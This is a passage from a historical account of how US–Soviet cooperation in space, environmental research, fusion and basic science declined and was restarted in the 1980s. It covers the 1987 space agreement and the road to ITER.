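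The Soviet Union launched the first satellite for the system in June 1982, weeks after the space agreement lapsed. The first American satellite followed in March 1983 but failed in June 1984, and the United States did not replace it until December. For those six months, as in the first nine, the system depended entirely on Soviet satellites. The four countries nevertheless signed a new agreement in October 1984 to run the service through 1990. By the time they signed, other countries, including Norway, Britain and Bulgaria, had joined.

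The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the system had helped save about 374 people by April 1985. None was from the Soviet Union or its allies, because Soviet ships and aircraft did not routinely carry working beacons, while more than 200,000 American civil aircraft did. If the United States had withdrawn in protest at Soviet conduct, it would have put its own pilots and sailors at risk. The Soviet Union gained a prominent role in a humanitarian project, and Soviet officials had wanted a compatible system for the merchant fleet.

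The design avoided most security objections. Each side built and controlled its own satellites and ground stations, and the two sides exchanged no technology. They only had to agree on frequencies, coordinate orbits and pass messages between control centres. Either system could work alone, but together they covered the Earth more often and could keep going when a satellite failed. The arrangement would not suit every kind of cooperation, because Americans and Soviets had little direct contact apart from the messages and occasional planning meetings. The project therefore did much less than the biosatellites to keep specialists working together.

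### Venus data and conversations by satellite

Some scientists exchanged information without a formal arrangement. Soviet researchers presented radar data from Venera 15 and 16, two spacecraft orbiting Venus, at American conferences and universities. They also traded chemical measurements from earlier Venera missions for elevation maps of the planet from NASA's Pioneer Venus. The two sides discussed lightning on Venus, the solar wind and landing sites for an upcoming Soviet mission.

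These contacts grew out of earlier official cooperation. *Soviet Space Cooperation on Lunar Planetary Activities* describes informal talks in Moscow in November 1977, where American and Soviet planetary specialists discussed how to work together on Venus. The working group that had brought them together no longer existed, but they still had complementary data and knew whom to contact. American scientists particularly valued the exchanges because much of the Soviet data was unpublished. According to Zimmerman, the Soviet radar maps were so good that NASA had to improve the equipment for its planned Venus mission.

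As with the polymer-concrete project, officials could also use another agreement still in force. A working group on climate under the environment agreement met in January and February 1985 and considered using satellite data for joint studies of clouds, hurricanes and radiation at the Earth's surface. It had not yet decided whether to do the work itself or leave it to another body. The environment agreement was useful for weather research, one of the fields with no surviving space project, but it could not cover planetary missions or space medicine.

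Private organisers arranged conversations by satellite television. The Esalen Soviet-American Exchange Program held the first two in September 1982 and May 1983. At the second, US Congressman George Brown and Evgeny Velikhov, who was also taking part in the academies' arms-control talks, proposed a permanent US–Soviet satellite link. In another conversation, in September 1984, four American and three Soviet scientists, including Roald Sagdeev, discussed fusion, astrophysics, seismology and biophysics. These meetings needed no space agreement because participants used satellites only to talk. They helped people stay in touch but could not authorise a joint experiment.

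### The limits of informal cooperation

By 1984 Soviet officials were warning that even contacts between individual scientists could not last without a government agreement. They wanted a formal agreement, so they had an interest in saying this. The warning was too pessimistic in the short term, because another biosatellite flew in 1985 and the VEGA probes continued to Halley's Comet.

Over a longer period, however, the officials had a point. The 1983 biosatellite flight, the Halley group, the rescue system and the Venus exchanges had all originated before the lapse. As under the dormant agreements, existing work could continue, but nobody had a regular way to choose new projects. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that activity in every area had remained very low.

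Both governments held up new proposals. NASA wanted to provide an instrument to analyse plasma, the electrically charged gas between the planets, for a Soviet mission due to pass Mars and its moon Phobos in 1988. The instrument would use equipment already on the market in the mid-1970s, but a Defense Department review of the technology risks was overdue in January 1985. Reagan had meanwhile offered Moscow a simulated rescue in which astronauts and cosmonauts would practise helping each other in orbit. Zimmerman called it the only new initiative in the field. Soviet officials gave no substantive answer and cited SDI as an obstacle.

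Zimmerman also saw a risk for Washington in leaving matters as they were, because private groups had begun arranging cooperation that could "move beyond direct USG [US government] influence". This gave the State Department its own reason to bring space cooperation back under a formal agreement, and Zimmerman's memorandum set out three ways to do it.

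## The 1987 space agreement and what it produced

George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed a new space agreement in Moscow on 15 April 1987, nearly five years after the old one lapsed. Most American officials who dealt with the subject had wanted one since early 1985. But for two years the Soviet government refused to discuss wider cooperation in space without progress on space weapons, and Gorbachev dropped that condition only in mid-1986. Specialists and diplomats then agreed on a list of projects and a text within about two months of their first meeting, but the text was not signed for more than five months after that.

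### The offer of a rescue in orbit

In January 1984 the Reagan administration made its first offer, privately proposing a single flight in which the Space Shuttle and the Soviet station Salyut 7 would practise a rescue, according to a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (1995). The two craft would meet and fly side by side. An astronaut with a jet backpack could cross to the Salyut and perhaps push a cosmonaut back to the Shuttle, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press explained in *Russians turn down joint space mission* (1985). The plan avoided the expensive part of Apollo–Soyuz, a docking mechanism that both sides could use. But the Americans would be rescuing the Soviets, which may have been one reason Moscow responded coolly.

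Reagan made the offer public on 27 June 1984, in the speech that also announced talks on the exchanges agreement. Morgan reports that Reagan was preempting the Senate. Later that day, Spark Matsunaga of Hawaii and seven other senators introduced legislation on emergency help in space. Matsunaga argued that the openness this required would give Americans "a window into Soviet space activities".

Matsunaga was also behind the resolution that became *Public Law 98-562* (U.S. Congress, 1984), which Reagan signed on 30 October. Congress asked the president to try to renew the lapsed agreement "at the earliest practicable date", keep pressing for the rescue mission, and seek talks with Moscow and other governments on further joint work, from space medicine to crewed exploration. Congress set no deadline, provided no money, and wrote only that the president "should" seek renewal, although Morgan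 describes the resolution as committing Reagan to do so.

In the preamble, Congress warned of an arms race in space and looked forward to colonies there. Reagan called parts of the preamble "very speculative" in his signing statement (copy in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library), but added that he was prepared to work with the Soviets on space programmes that benefited both sides. Officials who wanted to move faster could now quote that sentence, which Zimmerman, at the State Department, called a lever.

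### Three ways to restart

Zimmerman's memorandum of 16 January 1985 gave the State Department three options, the most direct of which was to renew the 1972 agreement. Its fifth article let the two governments add other fields by mutual consent, so it could cover nearly everything officials had in mind, including the rescue and future asteroid missions. Only small points would have to change, such as references to the old cultural agreement. Zimmerman also thought Congress and Western publics would notice renewal most. But the agreement had lapsed over Poland, so renewal would make sense only if relations with that country had improved enough.

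A new umbrella agreement would have no such association. Washington could propose talks, announce them and then proceed at its own pace while NASA worked out what it wanted. Officials could also make it an agreement between agencies, which would attract less attention and might be less affected the next time relations worsened. Zimmerman wrote that "an umbrella agreement is still an umbrella agreement" and doubted that the new text would differ much from the old, because any draft broad enough to cover the field would end up close to it.

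The third possibility was a separate memorandum for each project. This would let Washington move one step at a time, again with no direct link to Poland. Zimmerman's first word on the disadvantages was "Agony". Each memorandum would give somebody another chance to derail the work, whatever its scientific value.

Crewed flights had dominated the earlier cooperation, which also included some planetary research. Zimmerman suggested giving priority to missions to planets, moons, asteroids and comets, since both countries already planned such missions and were short of money for them. He also thought the Soviets had become better partners, because NASA no longer needed to teach them how to dock and they had grown more open with their results.

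In early February the Soviet office recommended renewal, along with the rescue mission and an event for the tenth anniversary of Apollo–Soyuz. It argued mainly that an offer of peaceful cooperation would help Washington answer Moscow's public claim that SDI would militarise space. By 22 March the department had settled on a vaguer proposal for talks to "establish a firm basis" for cooperation, which Reagan would announce in a speech a week later.

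White House staff gave the Defense Department and the CIA until the end of the day to comment, and both wanted more time. The Defense Department wanted to know what the cooperation would involve, and asked for a narrower sentence in the speech. The State Department had written about expanding into "activities which are broader in scope", but the revised draft was limited to a promise to build on the existing joint programmes. The CIA asked whether the initiative might weaken the American position on SDI and give Moscow a propaganda success. It also questioned the timing, because a Soviet sentry in East Germany had just shot and killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson.

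Gilbert Rye, who handled space policy at the National Security Council, thought none of these points serious enough to stop the plan, and Jack Matlock agreed. Morgan reports that Reagan nevertheless took the invitation out of the speech because of Nicholson's death. One idea he might have offered was a Shuttle flight to help repair Salyut 7, which had lost power and contact with Earth that month. Soviet cosmonauts repaired it themselves between June and September.

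A killing had stopped an American initiative just as it was about to begin, as had happened after the shooting down of the Korean airliner in 1983. The delay probably mattered less this time, because Moscow was not yet willing to accept the initiative.

### Why Moscow dropped its condition

Whenever American diplomats raised the rescue mission, Soviet officials said it was out of the question while the United States was trying to "militarize space". In private they also showed keen interest in renewing cooperation. In July 1985 James Beggs, the head of NASA, said publicly that Moscow had turned the mission down "flat, without explanation". He may have meant that the final refusal did not repeat the argument about militarizing space, which both sides knew well by then.

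The Office of Technology Assessment found that from the summer of 1984 Moscow made any expansion of civil cooperation, not just the rescue, depend on progress in space arms control. At the United Nations in September 1985, Shevardnadze turned this condition into a proposal for a worldwide programme of peaceful space research, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Shevardnadze Proposes a World 'Star Peace' Program*. The name was a reply to "Star Wars", the popular term for SDI. Charles Redman, a State Department spokesman, answered that Washington supported peaceful cooperation and saw "no linkage" between it and research on strategic defences.

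Washington had used the same tactic over Afghanistan and Poland, and it worked no better for Moscow. Reagan was unlikely to give up a central defence programme for a joint flight and some planetary data, and American scientists could still get part of what they wanted through third countries and the biosatellites.

On 9 January 1986, seven weeks after the Geneva summit, the Communist Party's Central Committee ordered a study of "large-scale cooperation" with the United States in space. The order and the reply are both in the CPSU Central Committee's *On cooperation with the USA in the field of peaceful space exploration* (1986). The Soviet Academy, the Foreign Ministry, the ministry that built rockets and the commission that supervised the arms industry took nearly seven months to reply. Five men signed the recommendation of 30 July, including Shevardnadze, the defence minister Sergei Sokolov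 and Anatoly Aleksandrov, the Academy's president, so the officials best placed to object on security grounds had already agreed.

They advised inviting the Americans to resume joint work on space physics, meteorology, biology and medicine, and search-and-rescue satellites. Each country might also put scientific equipment on the other's crewed spacecraft and stations. They proposed coordinating the Mars missions that the two countries already planned, and perhaps collecting Martian soil samples together in the late 1990s. They thought it unwise to suggest a joint crewed flight to Mars yet, because of its cost and complexity.

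The party leadership approved in August and told the Foreign Ministry to raise the matter with the Americans. Twelve names appear on the voting sheet, and the eight legible votes are all in favour.

None of these papers mentions SDI. Gorbachev had dropped the arms-control requirement in an exchange of letters with Reagan in mid-1986, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but the United States had not cut back SDI. The programme was the main reason the two leaders failed to reach an arms agreement at their Reykjavik summit, two months after the August decision.

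The Soviet officials did not record why the condition was dropped, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Two years of refusals had not slowed SDI, and they had hurt Soviet science. The Phobos mission to Mars was due for launch in 1988 and could use NASA's large antennas, which had just tracked the VEGA probes. The balance in crewed flight had also shifted, so a Soviet offer to cooperate in the summer of 1986 could not look like a request for rescue. The Shuttle *Challenger* had exploded that January, which grounded the American fleet, and the Soviet Union had launched its new station, Mir, three weeks later.

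Cooperation also had propaganda value. The State Department had wanted it in 1985 because it would make American space policy look peaceful, and Moscow had the same reason to withhold it. But cooperation could also help the Soviet case by giving Gorbachev a practical example of what he said space should be for. He could keep opposing SDI in the arms talks, where he had more to bargain with. In February 1987 he similarly stopped insisting that a treaty on medium-range missiles wait for a settlement of SDI. The change in space policy therefore looks more like a decision to stop letting SDI hold up other agreements than a concession over SDI.

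American and Soviet accounts differ on who made the first move. The Office of Technology Assessment says Moscow accepted an American proposal for exploratory talks, while Soviet officials wrote that they had invited the Americans. Both versions may be accurate. Each government could treat the restart as its own idea, which can only have helped.

### From a list of projects to a signature

The experts met in Moscow in September 1986. Burton Edelson, who ran space science at NASA, said they wanted to "pin down certain areas" of common interest in case the subject came up at a summit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviets Meet on Space Cooperation*. The experts agreed on a list of sixteen areas.

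After choosing projects, the two sides wrote an agreement in a five-day session at the NAS in Washington around the turn of October and November, only weeks after Reykjavik. This reversed the order of the 1972 science and technology agreement, which the governments had signed before they chose any projects.

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pact Drafted for Soviet, U.S. Space Cooperation*, the negotiators had no authority to sign the agreement, and officials expected Reagan and Gorbachev to sign it at their next summit. No summit was imminent, and by April 1987 the governments had decided not to wait for one. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed at the end of a visit mainly about missiles, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Arms Deal 'At Hand,' Shultz Says*. Two days earlier, Shultz had attended a Passover dinner with refuseniks. The Soviet press agency Tass complained of interference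 in Soviet internal affairs, apparently referring to the dinner, but the signing went ahead.

The agreement was signed 39 months after the rescue offer of January 1984 and just under 17 months after the Geneva summit. Drafting took little of that time. The Soviet condition accounted for most of the 39 months, and the last five were spent waiting for a ceremony that never took place.

### What the two governments agreed

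The agreement that Shultz and Shevardnadze signed in 1987 has seven short articles and an annex. The preamble cites the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the exchanges agreement signed at Geneva. The first article lists five fields: solar system exploration, astronomy and astrophysics, earth sciences, solar–terrestrial physics (the study of how the Sun affects space around the Earth), and space biology and medicine.

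Each field got a joint working group, run by NASA on the American side and the Academy's Interkosmos council on the Soviet side. The groups could only make recommendations, which each government had to approve under its own procedures before any work began. The agencies had to tell each other within three months what action their governments had taken.

The 1970s suggest why that deadline was useful. In June 1978, when Aleksandrov complained about delays to the Shuttle–Salyut docking, NASA's head could only reply that the issues had proved "far more complex" than expected. A deadline for replies makes it harder to pass off silence as routine, but it would not have saved the project, because a government can still say no or say that it is undecided.

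All work had to respect national laws and regulations and stay "within the limits of available funds". Neither government promised money, so NASA again had to use its ordinary budget. The agreement took effect on signature and ran for five years. The governments could extend it for five more by exchanging notes, and either could end it on six months' notice. A government could therefore exploit the expiry date as easily as in 1982.

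Another article protected each side's cooperation with other countries and international organisations, so neither could use the agreement to justify moving the Halley's Comet group or the search-and-rescue satellites under bilateral control.

The annex lists the sixteen projects. The table groups them by field and shows which ones took up earlier work.

| Field | Projects in the annex | Earlier work |
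|---|---|---|
| Solar system exploration | Coordinate the Phobos, Vesta and Mars Observer missions; track the Phobos and Vesta landers with NASA antennas; invite scientists onto each other's missions; study Mars landing sites; exchange Venus data; exchange data on cosmic dust, meteorites and lunar material | Venus exchanges continued through the lapse; NASA tracked the VEGA probes; lunar exchanges began in 1971 |
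| Astronomy and astrophysics | Exchange data in radio astronomy; in gamma-ray, X-ray and submillimetre astronomy; and on gamma-ray bursts | Little or none during the lapse |
| Solar–terrestrial physics | Coordinate observations and exchange data | Little or none, though Moscow wanted to join an international programme |
| Earth sciences | Coordinate studies of global environmental change | A working group of the 1970s; climate talks under the environment agreement |
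| Space biology and medicine | Cooperate on the Cosmos biosatellites; exchange medical data from crewed flights; exchange data on metabolism in space; explore joint experiments; publish a second edition of a joint textbook | Biosatellites and medical exchanges continued through the lapse; the textbook dates from the 1970s |

Four of the sixteen projects had hardly stopped: the Venus data, the biosatellites, the medical data from crewed flights and the metabolism research. The agreement replaced their improvised permission with standing permission. Several others, such as tracking Soviet probes, had a recent precedent. Negotiators had learned from the surviving contacts what worked and who could do it, which is probably one reason they settled the list so quickly.

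The 1987 agreement was closest to Zimmerman's second option, a new umbrella agreement. Its annex added much of the control he had attached to his third option, because every project had to be on a list approved by both governments, and changing the list required their written agreement. Zimmerman had expected a new text to closely resemble the old one. The working arrangements were similar, but the old agreement had left the range of projects open. The Office of Technology Assessment traces the new restrictions to the experience of the 1970s.

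The other major difference was in crewed flight. Both earlier versions had included a docking project, but the 1987 agreement included no joint crewed mission. Moscow had been ready to discuss equipment on each other's stations, but the annex provided only for exploring whether joint medical experiments were feasible. The Soviet idea of bringing back soil from Mars was reduced to studies of where to land.

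### The technology objection

American critics had worried about losing technology to the Soviets since Apollo–Soyuz. In a public debate in December 1977, former astronaut Walter Cunningham said of the mission, "we were had!" Fellow former astronaut Harrison Schmitt replied that the United States had learned about Soviet spaceflight and handed over nothing that mattered. Government reviewers found no loss of technology, though they thought the Soviets had learned a good deal about how NASA managed large projects. They still recommended keeping further work at arm's length and having several agencies review every proposal.

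Small things could decide those reviews. Officials had cleared one American instrument for the VEGA mission because it was "not sophisticated" enough to count as space hardware. In December 1984 a second instrument, meant for Phobos, was under the same review. It was probably the plasma analyser that NASA had proposed. Then the builder of the first instrument announced publicly that he had outmanoeuvred the Washington bureaucracy. The agencies were furious, and further approvals stopped, although Zimmerman had expected the Phobos instrument to pass.

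The 1986 negotiators met the objection mostly through their choice of projects. Ten of the sixteen involved exchanging data, which each side could collect with its own equipment, and none required a shared spacecraft or docking system. The biosatellites carried American instruments, but the US government had been approving those since 1975. Article 2 allowed the exchange of scientific equipment "where appropriate", and the clause on national laws kept American export controls in force over anything sent to Moscow.

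These terms answered the charge that a general agreement would allow technology transfer without oversight. They left the agencies to argue case by case over how much Soviet engineers would learn from any one instrument. Zimmerman had predicted that separate agreements for each project would be agonizing. The umbrella agreement spared the diplomats some of that difficulty, but NASA still had to get individual instruments through review.

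### What came of it

The working group of space biologists and doctors met first, spending six days in Moscow, apparently in August 1987, according to Reichhardt's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open*. This was 21 months after the Geneva summit and about four months after the signing, a slightly shorter wait than the computer group had in 1972. The members tentatively agreed to exchange data, update the textbook and form a subgroup on extraterrestrial biology. They also confirmed that American experiments would fly on a biosatellite due for launch the following month.

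That flight, Cosmos 1887, launched in September 1987. Cosmos 2044 followed in September 1989 and Cosmos 2229 in December 1992. The agreement allowed an existing series to continue without a new political argument over each flight.

The planetary scientists were more ambitious. In December 1987 they signed a follow-up accord in Moscow to exchange data from uncrewed missions to Mars and Venus, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pact Furthers U.S.-Soviet Plans to Explore Mars*. Five American scientists were to take part in the Phobos mission, and the two sides were considering doubling that number. The Soviets wanted ten places on NASA's Mars Observer. Samuel Keller, a senior NASA science official, saw "a strong possibility" that each country would fly instruments on the other's spacecraft.

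Most of this produced little, for technical reasons. The first three projects in the annex depended on the Phobos, Vesta and Mars Observer missions. The Soviet Union launched two Phobos probes in July 1988. Controllers lost the first about two months later after sending it a faulty command. The second reached Mars in January 1989 and returned pictures and measurements, but it stopped transmitting in March before it could release its landers, so NASA's antennas had no lander to track. Vesta never flew. Mars Observer, which NASA had hoped to launch in 1990, did not launch until September 1992.

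At the Moscow summit in May 1988, the governments announced two additions to the annex, which allowed them to exchange instruments for uncrewed spacecraft and share plans for future missions. Gorbachev also wanted a joint expedition to Mars, but Washington declined. American agencies would not approve a more prominent joint programme of robotic Mars exploration, or crewed cooperation beyond medical research.

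The best-known use of the new permission was the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer, an American instrument that maps the ozone layer by measuring the ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scatters back into space. The Soviet Union launched it on a Meteor-3 weather satellite in August 1991. NASA and its Soviet partners had taken more than two years to move from an agreement in principle to a signed memorandum, mainly because American agencies were negotiating with one another over technology controls.

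That was a long time for a rebuilt engineering model of an instrument that NASA had first launched in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the compromise to political change in Eastern Europe and the need for an unbroken ozone record. American engineers were still in Moscow checking the instrument when hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Most of the instruments exchanged were American ones for Soviet spacecraft. No Russian instrument flew on an American spacecraft until November 1994, when NASA launched a gamma-ray burst detector.

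The 1987 agreement had no article on crewed flight, so specialists raised the subject in the working group on biology and medicine. At the group's third meeting, at Kislovodsk in southern Russia in December 1989, members talked informally about sending an American to Mir and flying a cosmonaut on the Shuttle. That same month a private American company, Payload Systems, began growing protein crystals on Mir under a commercial contract, well before NASA had any agreement to use the station. The exchange of crews needed a much warmer political climate. On 31 July 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a supplement to the 1987 agreement under which an astronaut would spend up to six months on Mir and a cosmonaut would fly on the Shuttle. They also created a working group on crewed flight.

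The Soviet Union dissolved five months later. Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin signed a successor agreement on 17 June 1992, two months after the first five-year term of the 1987 agreement ended. It opened cooperation to space technology, Mars exploration and joint missions with the Shuttle and Mir. The Office of Technology Assessment describes it as "enabling and permissive rather than restrictive".

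The working groups outlasted the agreement, which had not happened in 1982. In July 1992 the heads of NASA and the new Russian Space Agency kept the groups set up in 1987. They added life-support systems to the biology group's work and created another group for satellites that study the Earth.

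## Environment, fusion and basic science: three other outcomes

The space negotiators had to write a new agreement because the old one had expired, although several of its projects were still running. Officials who restarted work on the environment, nuclear fusion and basic science began from different positions. The environment and fusion agreements were both still in force. The environmental working groups still existed, and fusion researchers had a joint design study under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The science and technology agreement had lapsed, and the two governments disagreed about what should replace it.

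| | Environment | Fusion | Basic science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse or low point | No joint committee meeting after December 1979 | No bilateral exchanges in 1980 or 1981 | Agreement lapsed on 7 July 1982 |
| What survived | The agreement and its working groups | The atomic energy agreement and the design study | Individual visits between the academies |
| First offer | Reagan's speech of 27 June 1984 | Gorbachev's proposal, autumn 1985 | Soviet request in a 1984 draft of the exchanges agreement |
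| Signature | None needed | Tentative four-party agreement, October 1987 | 8 January 1989 |
| First joint work | Committee meeting, November 1985 | Design work, 1988 | After 6 May 1989 |
| Time from the Geneva summit to first joint work | None | At least 25 months | More than 41 months |

### The environment agreement

Under the 1972 agreement, specialists worked in eleven areas, including air and water pollution, nature reserves, earthquake prediction and how environmental change affects climate. Goldman (1985) counted about a hundred joint activities in the year beginning November 1976 in *Renewal of Environmental Exchanges Between United States and Soviet Union*. American seismologists set up their own instruments near the Nurek reservoir in Soviet Central Asia, while a Soviet team recorded earthquakes in central California with thirty seismometers. Other specialists compared ways of removing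 sulphur from gas at Severodonetsk and Boston.

The environmental agreement never lapsed, although Goldman, the associate director of Harvard's Russian Research Center, believed that the United States had terminated it after the invasion of Afghanistan. At Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev planned consultations under the "existing" agreement, according to their joint statement in the Reagan Library. The governments must have extended it when its five-year term ended in 1982, because it ran until May 1987. The space agreement also came up for renewal in May 1982, but Washington let it expire. American officials probably saw less risk of losing useful technology through pollution research than through spaceflight.

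The working group on climate kept going without the joint committee that was supposed to supervise it. The group first met in Leningrad in June 1974, according to the CIA's *Report of the First Meeting of Working Group VIII* (1974), and held its tenth meeting in January and February 1985. It averaged almost one meeting a year, even though half of that period fell within the freeze. By mid-1985 the group had discussed some technical aspects of nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the Earth. Scientists had developed the idea only in the early 1980s, so the group was doing more than finishing old work. But it still needed the committee's approval for a new joint project.

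Having an agreement in force did not by itself make the restart of environmental cooperation quick. Moscow had invited the Americans to another meeting of the joint committee before Reagan's speech on exchanges in June 1984, and Washington agreed to attend after it. Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had become the American co-chairman by July 1985. He described the plans to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, in a letter now in the Reagan Library's *U.S.-USSR Joint Committee on Cooperation in Environmental Protection* (2022). The committee was to meet in Moscow from 12 to 21 November 1985, about seventeen months after the speech. The space agreement took the same time to get from the Geneva summit to a signature, although the environment meeting required no new text.

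Thomas wrote mainly because he expected a Soviet proposal for joint research on nuclear winter. The Soviets might limit it to questions the climate group had already discussed, such as better models and the physical properties of dust and smoke. But Yuri Izrael, the Soviet co-chairman, might also want to study damage to food chains and ecosystems, which was well outside the group's field. The EPA had no research interest in nuclear winter, and Thomas wanted his response to fit the administration's policy.

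Keyworth passed the letter to the national security adviser in September. He warned that relations would be very sensitive until the summit, and he wanted the contacts "closely coordinated and managed". The White House had reason to be cautious because Moscow could have used alarming joint findings in its campaign against American nuclear policy. Environmental cooperation raised fewer problems over technology than space cooperation did, but it could be just as political.

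Thomas went to Moscow that November to discuss 30 to 40 working groups, according to the CIA. Their subjects included air pollution, the Arctic, the greenhouse effect and nuclear winter. The agreement covered only eleven areas, so the CIA was probably also counting smaller project groups. The CIA dated the visit to late November, but by 21 November Reagan and Gorbachev were already describing recent environmental talks as useful, so the meeting probably took place on or near the dates in Thomas's letter.

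At the summit, Gorbachev also offered to share unpublished Soviet predictions about earthquakes in California. Soviet scientists estimated a two-in-three chance of a magnitude 7.0 to 7.5 earthquake there within three years. On 1 March 1986 an American diplomat in Moscow told the Soviet Foreign Ministry that Reagan wanted to pursue the offer. Earthquake prediction was already one of the agreement's eleven areas, so the two governments did not need a new group for it.

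At the Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev approved joint studies of climate and environmental change, including the ozone layer and the future climate. The studies were based on the environment agreement and the new space agreement, according to the IAEA's *Text of the Joint U.S.-Soviet Summit Statement* (1987). At the joint committee's twelfth meeting, in January 1990, officials announced that studies to assess the degree of global warming would soon begin, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. After almost six years without a meeting, the committee had met three more times in just over four years.

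The agreement continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. The United States and Russia replaced it in June 1994, according to Law Insider's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2016).

### From a fusion workshop to ITER

A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In the leading design, the tokamak, magnets hold the hot fuel inside a ring-shaped chamber. The United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated formally on fusion since 1958, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Fusion as an International Program*, a chapter in a 1987 study for Congress. The atomic energy agreement of 1973 provided for twelve exchanges a year, six in each direction. The Americans limited these exchanges to theory and experiments and allowed no regular contact on technology.

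These exchanges stopped in 1980 and 1981 but resumed long before the Geneva summit. By 1982 American participation under the whole atomic energy agreement was back to three-quarters of its 1979 level. The agreement came up for renewal in June 1983. According to a White House memorandum in the Reagan Library, probably about this renewal, the State Department's main political argument was that an agreement in force would let Washington expand or reduce exchanges as relations changed. Reagan had also recently directed officials not to dismantle exchanges any further.

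In *Renewal of U.S.-Soviet Atomic Energy Agreement*, national security adviser William Clark passed on a recommendation that several agencies review each exchange to protect sensitive technology. The governments extended the agreement to June 1986, and it was still in use at the end of 1987.

Fusion scientists also met through INTOR, the International Tokamak Reactor study, which began in 1978 at the Soviet Union's suggestion. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community each had a team working on the same tasks at home. The teams met two or three times a year, for several weeks at a time, to compare results and plan further work. Soviet specialists were still in INTOR's working groups in January 1984, four months after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner.

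The Office of Technology Assessment described INTOR as the most extensive fusion project involving the Soviet Union, and found that it had not raised national security concerns. But INTOR's members worked part-time with no fixed schedule. Scientists who took part later remembered that "things started cycling", according to *40 years ago in Geneva*, an article by ITER, the organisation that now runs the reactor project. INTOR kept specialists working together, but it did not commit any government to building anything.

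Western governments were meanwhile discussing the next large fusion machine without Moscow. Following the 1982 economic summit at Versailles, they and Japan set up a fusion working group in 1983. Evgeny Velikhov, who led the Soviet fusion programme and took part in the academies' arms-control talks, thought the fusion discussions had stalled by 1985. He says in *Evgeny Velikhov* (Petrov, 2015) that he saw Gorbachev's coming visit to Paris as a chance to propose a joint project.

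Velikhov first tried the idea on Michael Roberts of the US Department of Energy in a Vienna restaurant. Roberts was sure nothing would come of it. But Gorbachev liked the proposal and brought Velikhov to his meeting with President François Mitterrand in October.

Roberts and Velikhov knew each other well. They had led their countries' delegations at a meeting of the joint fusion committee in Moscow on 19–20 September, about two weeks before the Paris talks. The committee normally met every year, and Roberts told Degitz (2015), in *Michael Roberts*, that these meetings had given the two sides time to build trust. Both men were speaking thirty years later about a project they had helped to create, but the Office of Technology Assessment's 1987 account supports the main sequence, in which Gorbachev raised fusion with Mitterrand in October and with Reagan at Geneva in November.

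In Washington, Jack Matlock and Alvin Trivelpiece, head of the Energy Department's research office, supported Velikhov. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Richard Perle opposed the plan. CIA director William Casey had also heard about the subject before the summit. In a note in the agency's *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (1985), he recorded a call from Energy Secretary John Herrington and arranged for a CIA specialist to contact Trivelpiece.

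Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion, without committing to a particular machine. Roberts later heard that Reagan liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together. In a fact sheet issued at Geneva, the White House promised to follow the rules of COCOM, the committee through which Western countries controlled strategic exports to the Soviet bloc.

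### The argument over fusion technology

The administration remained divided despite the promise. Fusion experiments used powerful particle beams, microwave equipment and instruments for measuring hot gas, all of which could have military uses. Opponents worried, as Tsypkin had about academic exchanges, that Soviet specialists would pick up know-how, and doubted that anyone could prevent this over years of work at a shared reactor.

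Supporters answered that fusion research was not secret and that its technology needed extensive redesign before it could be used in weapons. The United States was spending billions of dollars to adapt such technology for SDI. The Soviets also had useful knowledge to offer. John Sheffield of Oak Ridge National Laboratory pointed out that American researchers had learned how to make the gyrotron, a powerful microwave generator, from the Soviet programme. If a component was too sensitive to share, the partners could restrict its use, change the design or ask Moscow to supply it.

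These answers were fairly convincing for a design study, but less so for building and running a reactor. During that work, engineers would have to solve problems together, and much of what they learned would be hard to separate into safe and sensitive parts. The Office of Technology Assessment considered having each country build its own components and connect them at agreed points, but a fusion reactor was probably too complex for that. Using older technology would reduce the risk but make the machine less useful.

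The Americans proposed designing the reactor together without committing anyone to build it, so the administration could go ahead before settling its argument over construction, the hardest part of the problem. National teams would do most of the work at home, as they had under INTOR, but they would now work full-time, to a schedule, and coordinate research to support the design. After three years any partner could leave, build the machine alone or negotiate to build it with the others.

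All four partners had a financial reason to cooperate. The American fusion budget had fallen in real terms in nine of the previous ten years, and Soviet researchers were also under financial pressure. In one survey, INTOR participants estimated that building the reactor internationally would raise its total cost by about 70 per cent and add two years to the work. But if the four partners shared the cost equally, each would pay a little over two-fifths of the price of building it alone. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the increase could be smaller.

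In the White House's *Implementing Decisions of the Geneva Summit* (1986), dated 4 February, Reagan designated officials to follow up in areas where progress seemed possible. In April John Negroponte, an assistant secretary of state, discussed fusion with Velikhov in Moscow. By the end of the year the United States had proposed a four-party effort on what became ITER, the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor.

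According to the official history on the ITER website, the partners reached an agreement a year after Geneva, but this was probably only the American proposal. Representatives of all four partners first met in Vienna in March 1987 to discuss the project. In October, they tentatively agreed to design the reactor together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born*. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the plan in December, and design work began in 1988.

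This result came slowly, even though both the bilateral fusion agreement and the multilateral study had survived. Fusion scientists could resume ordinary exchanges while relations were still bad, but designing a major reactor was a new and much larger undertaking that needed four governments instead of two. The estimated cost of the design phase was $150 million to $200 million. The American share, $15 million to $20 million a year, was about three times what the United States had been spending on design studies.

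### A narrower science agreement

A few of the eleven working parties under the 1972 science and technology agreement produced respectable results, several achieved little, and others started too late to accomplish much before the agreement ended. This assessment comes from The Scientist's *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, which appears to describe the same programme.

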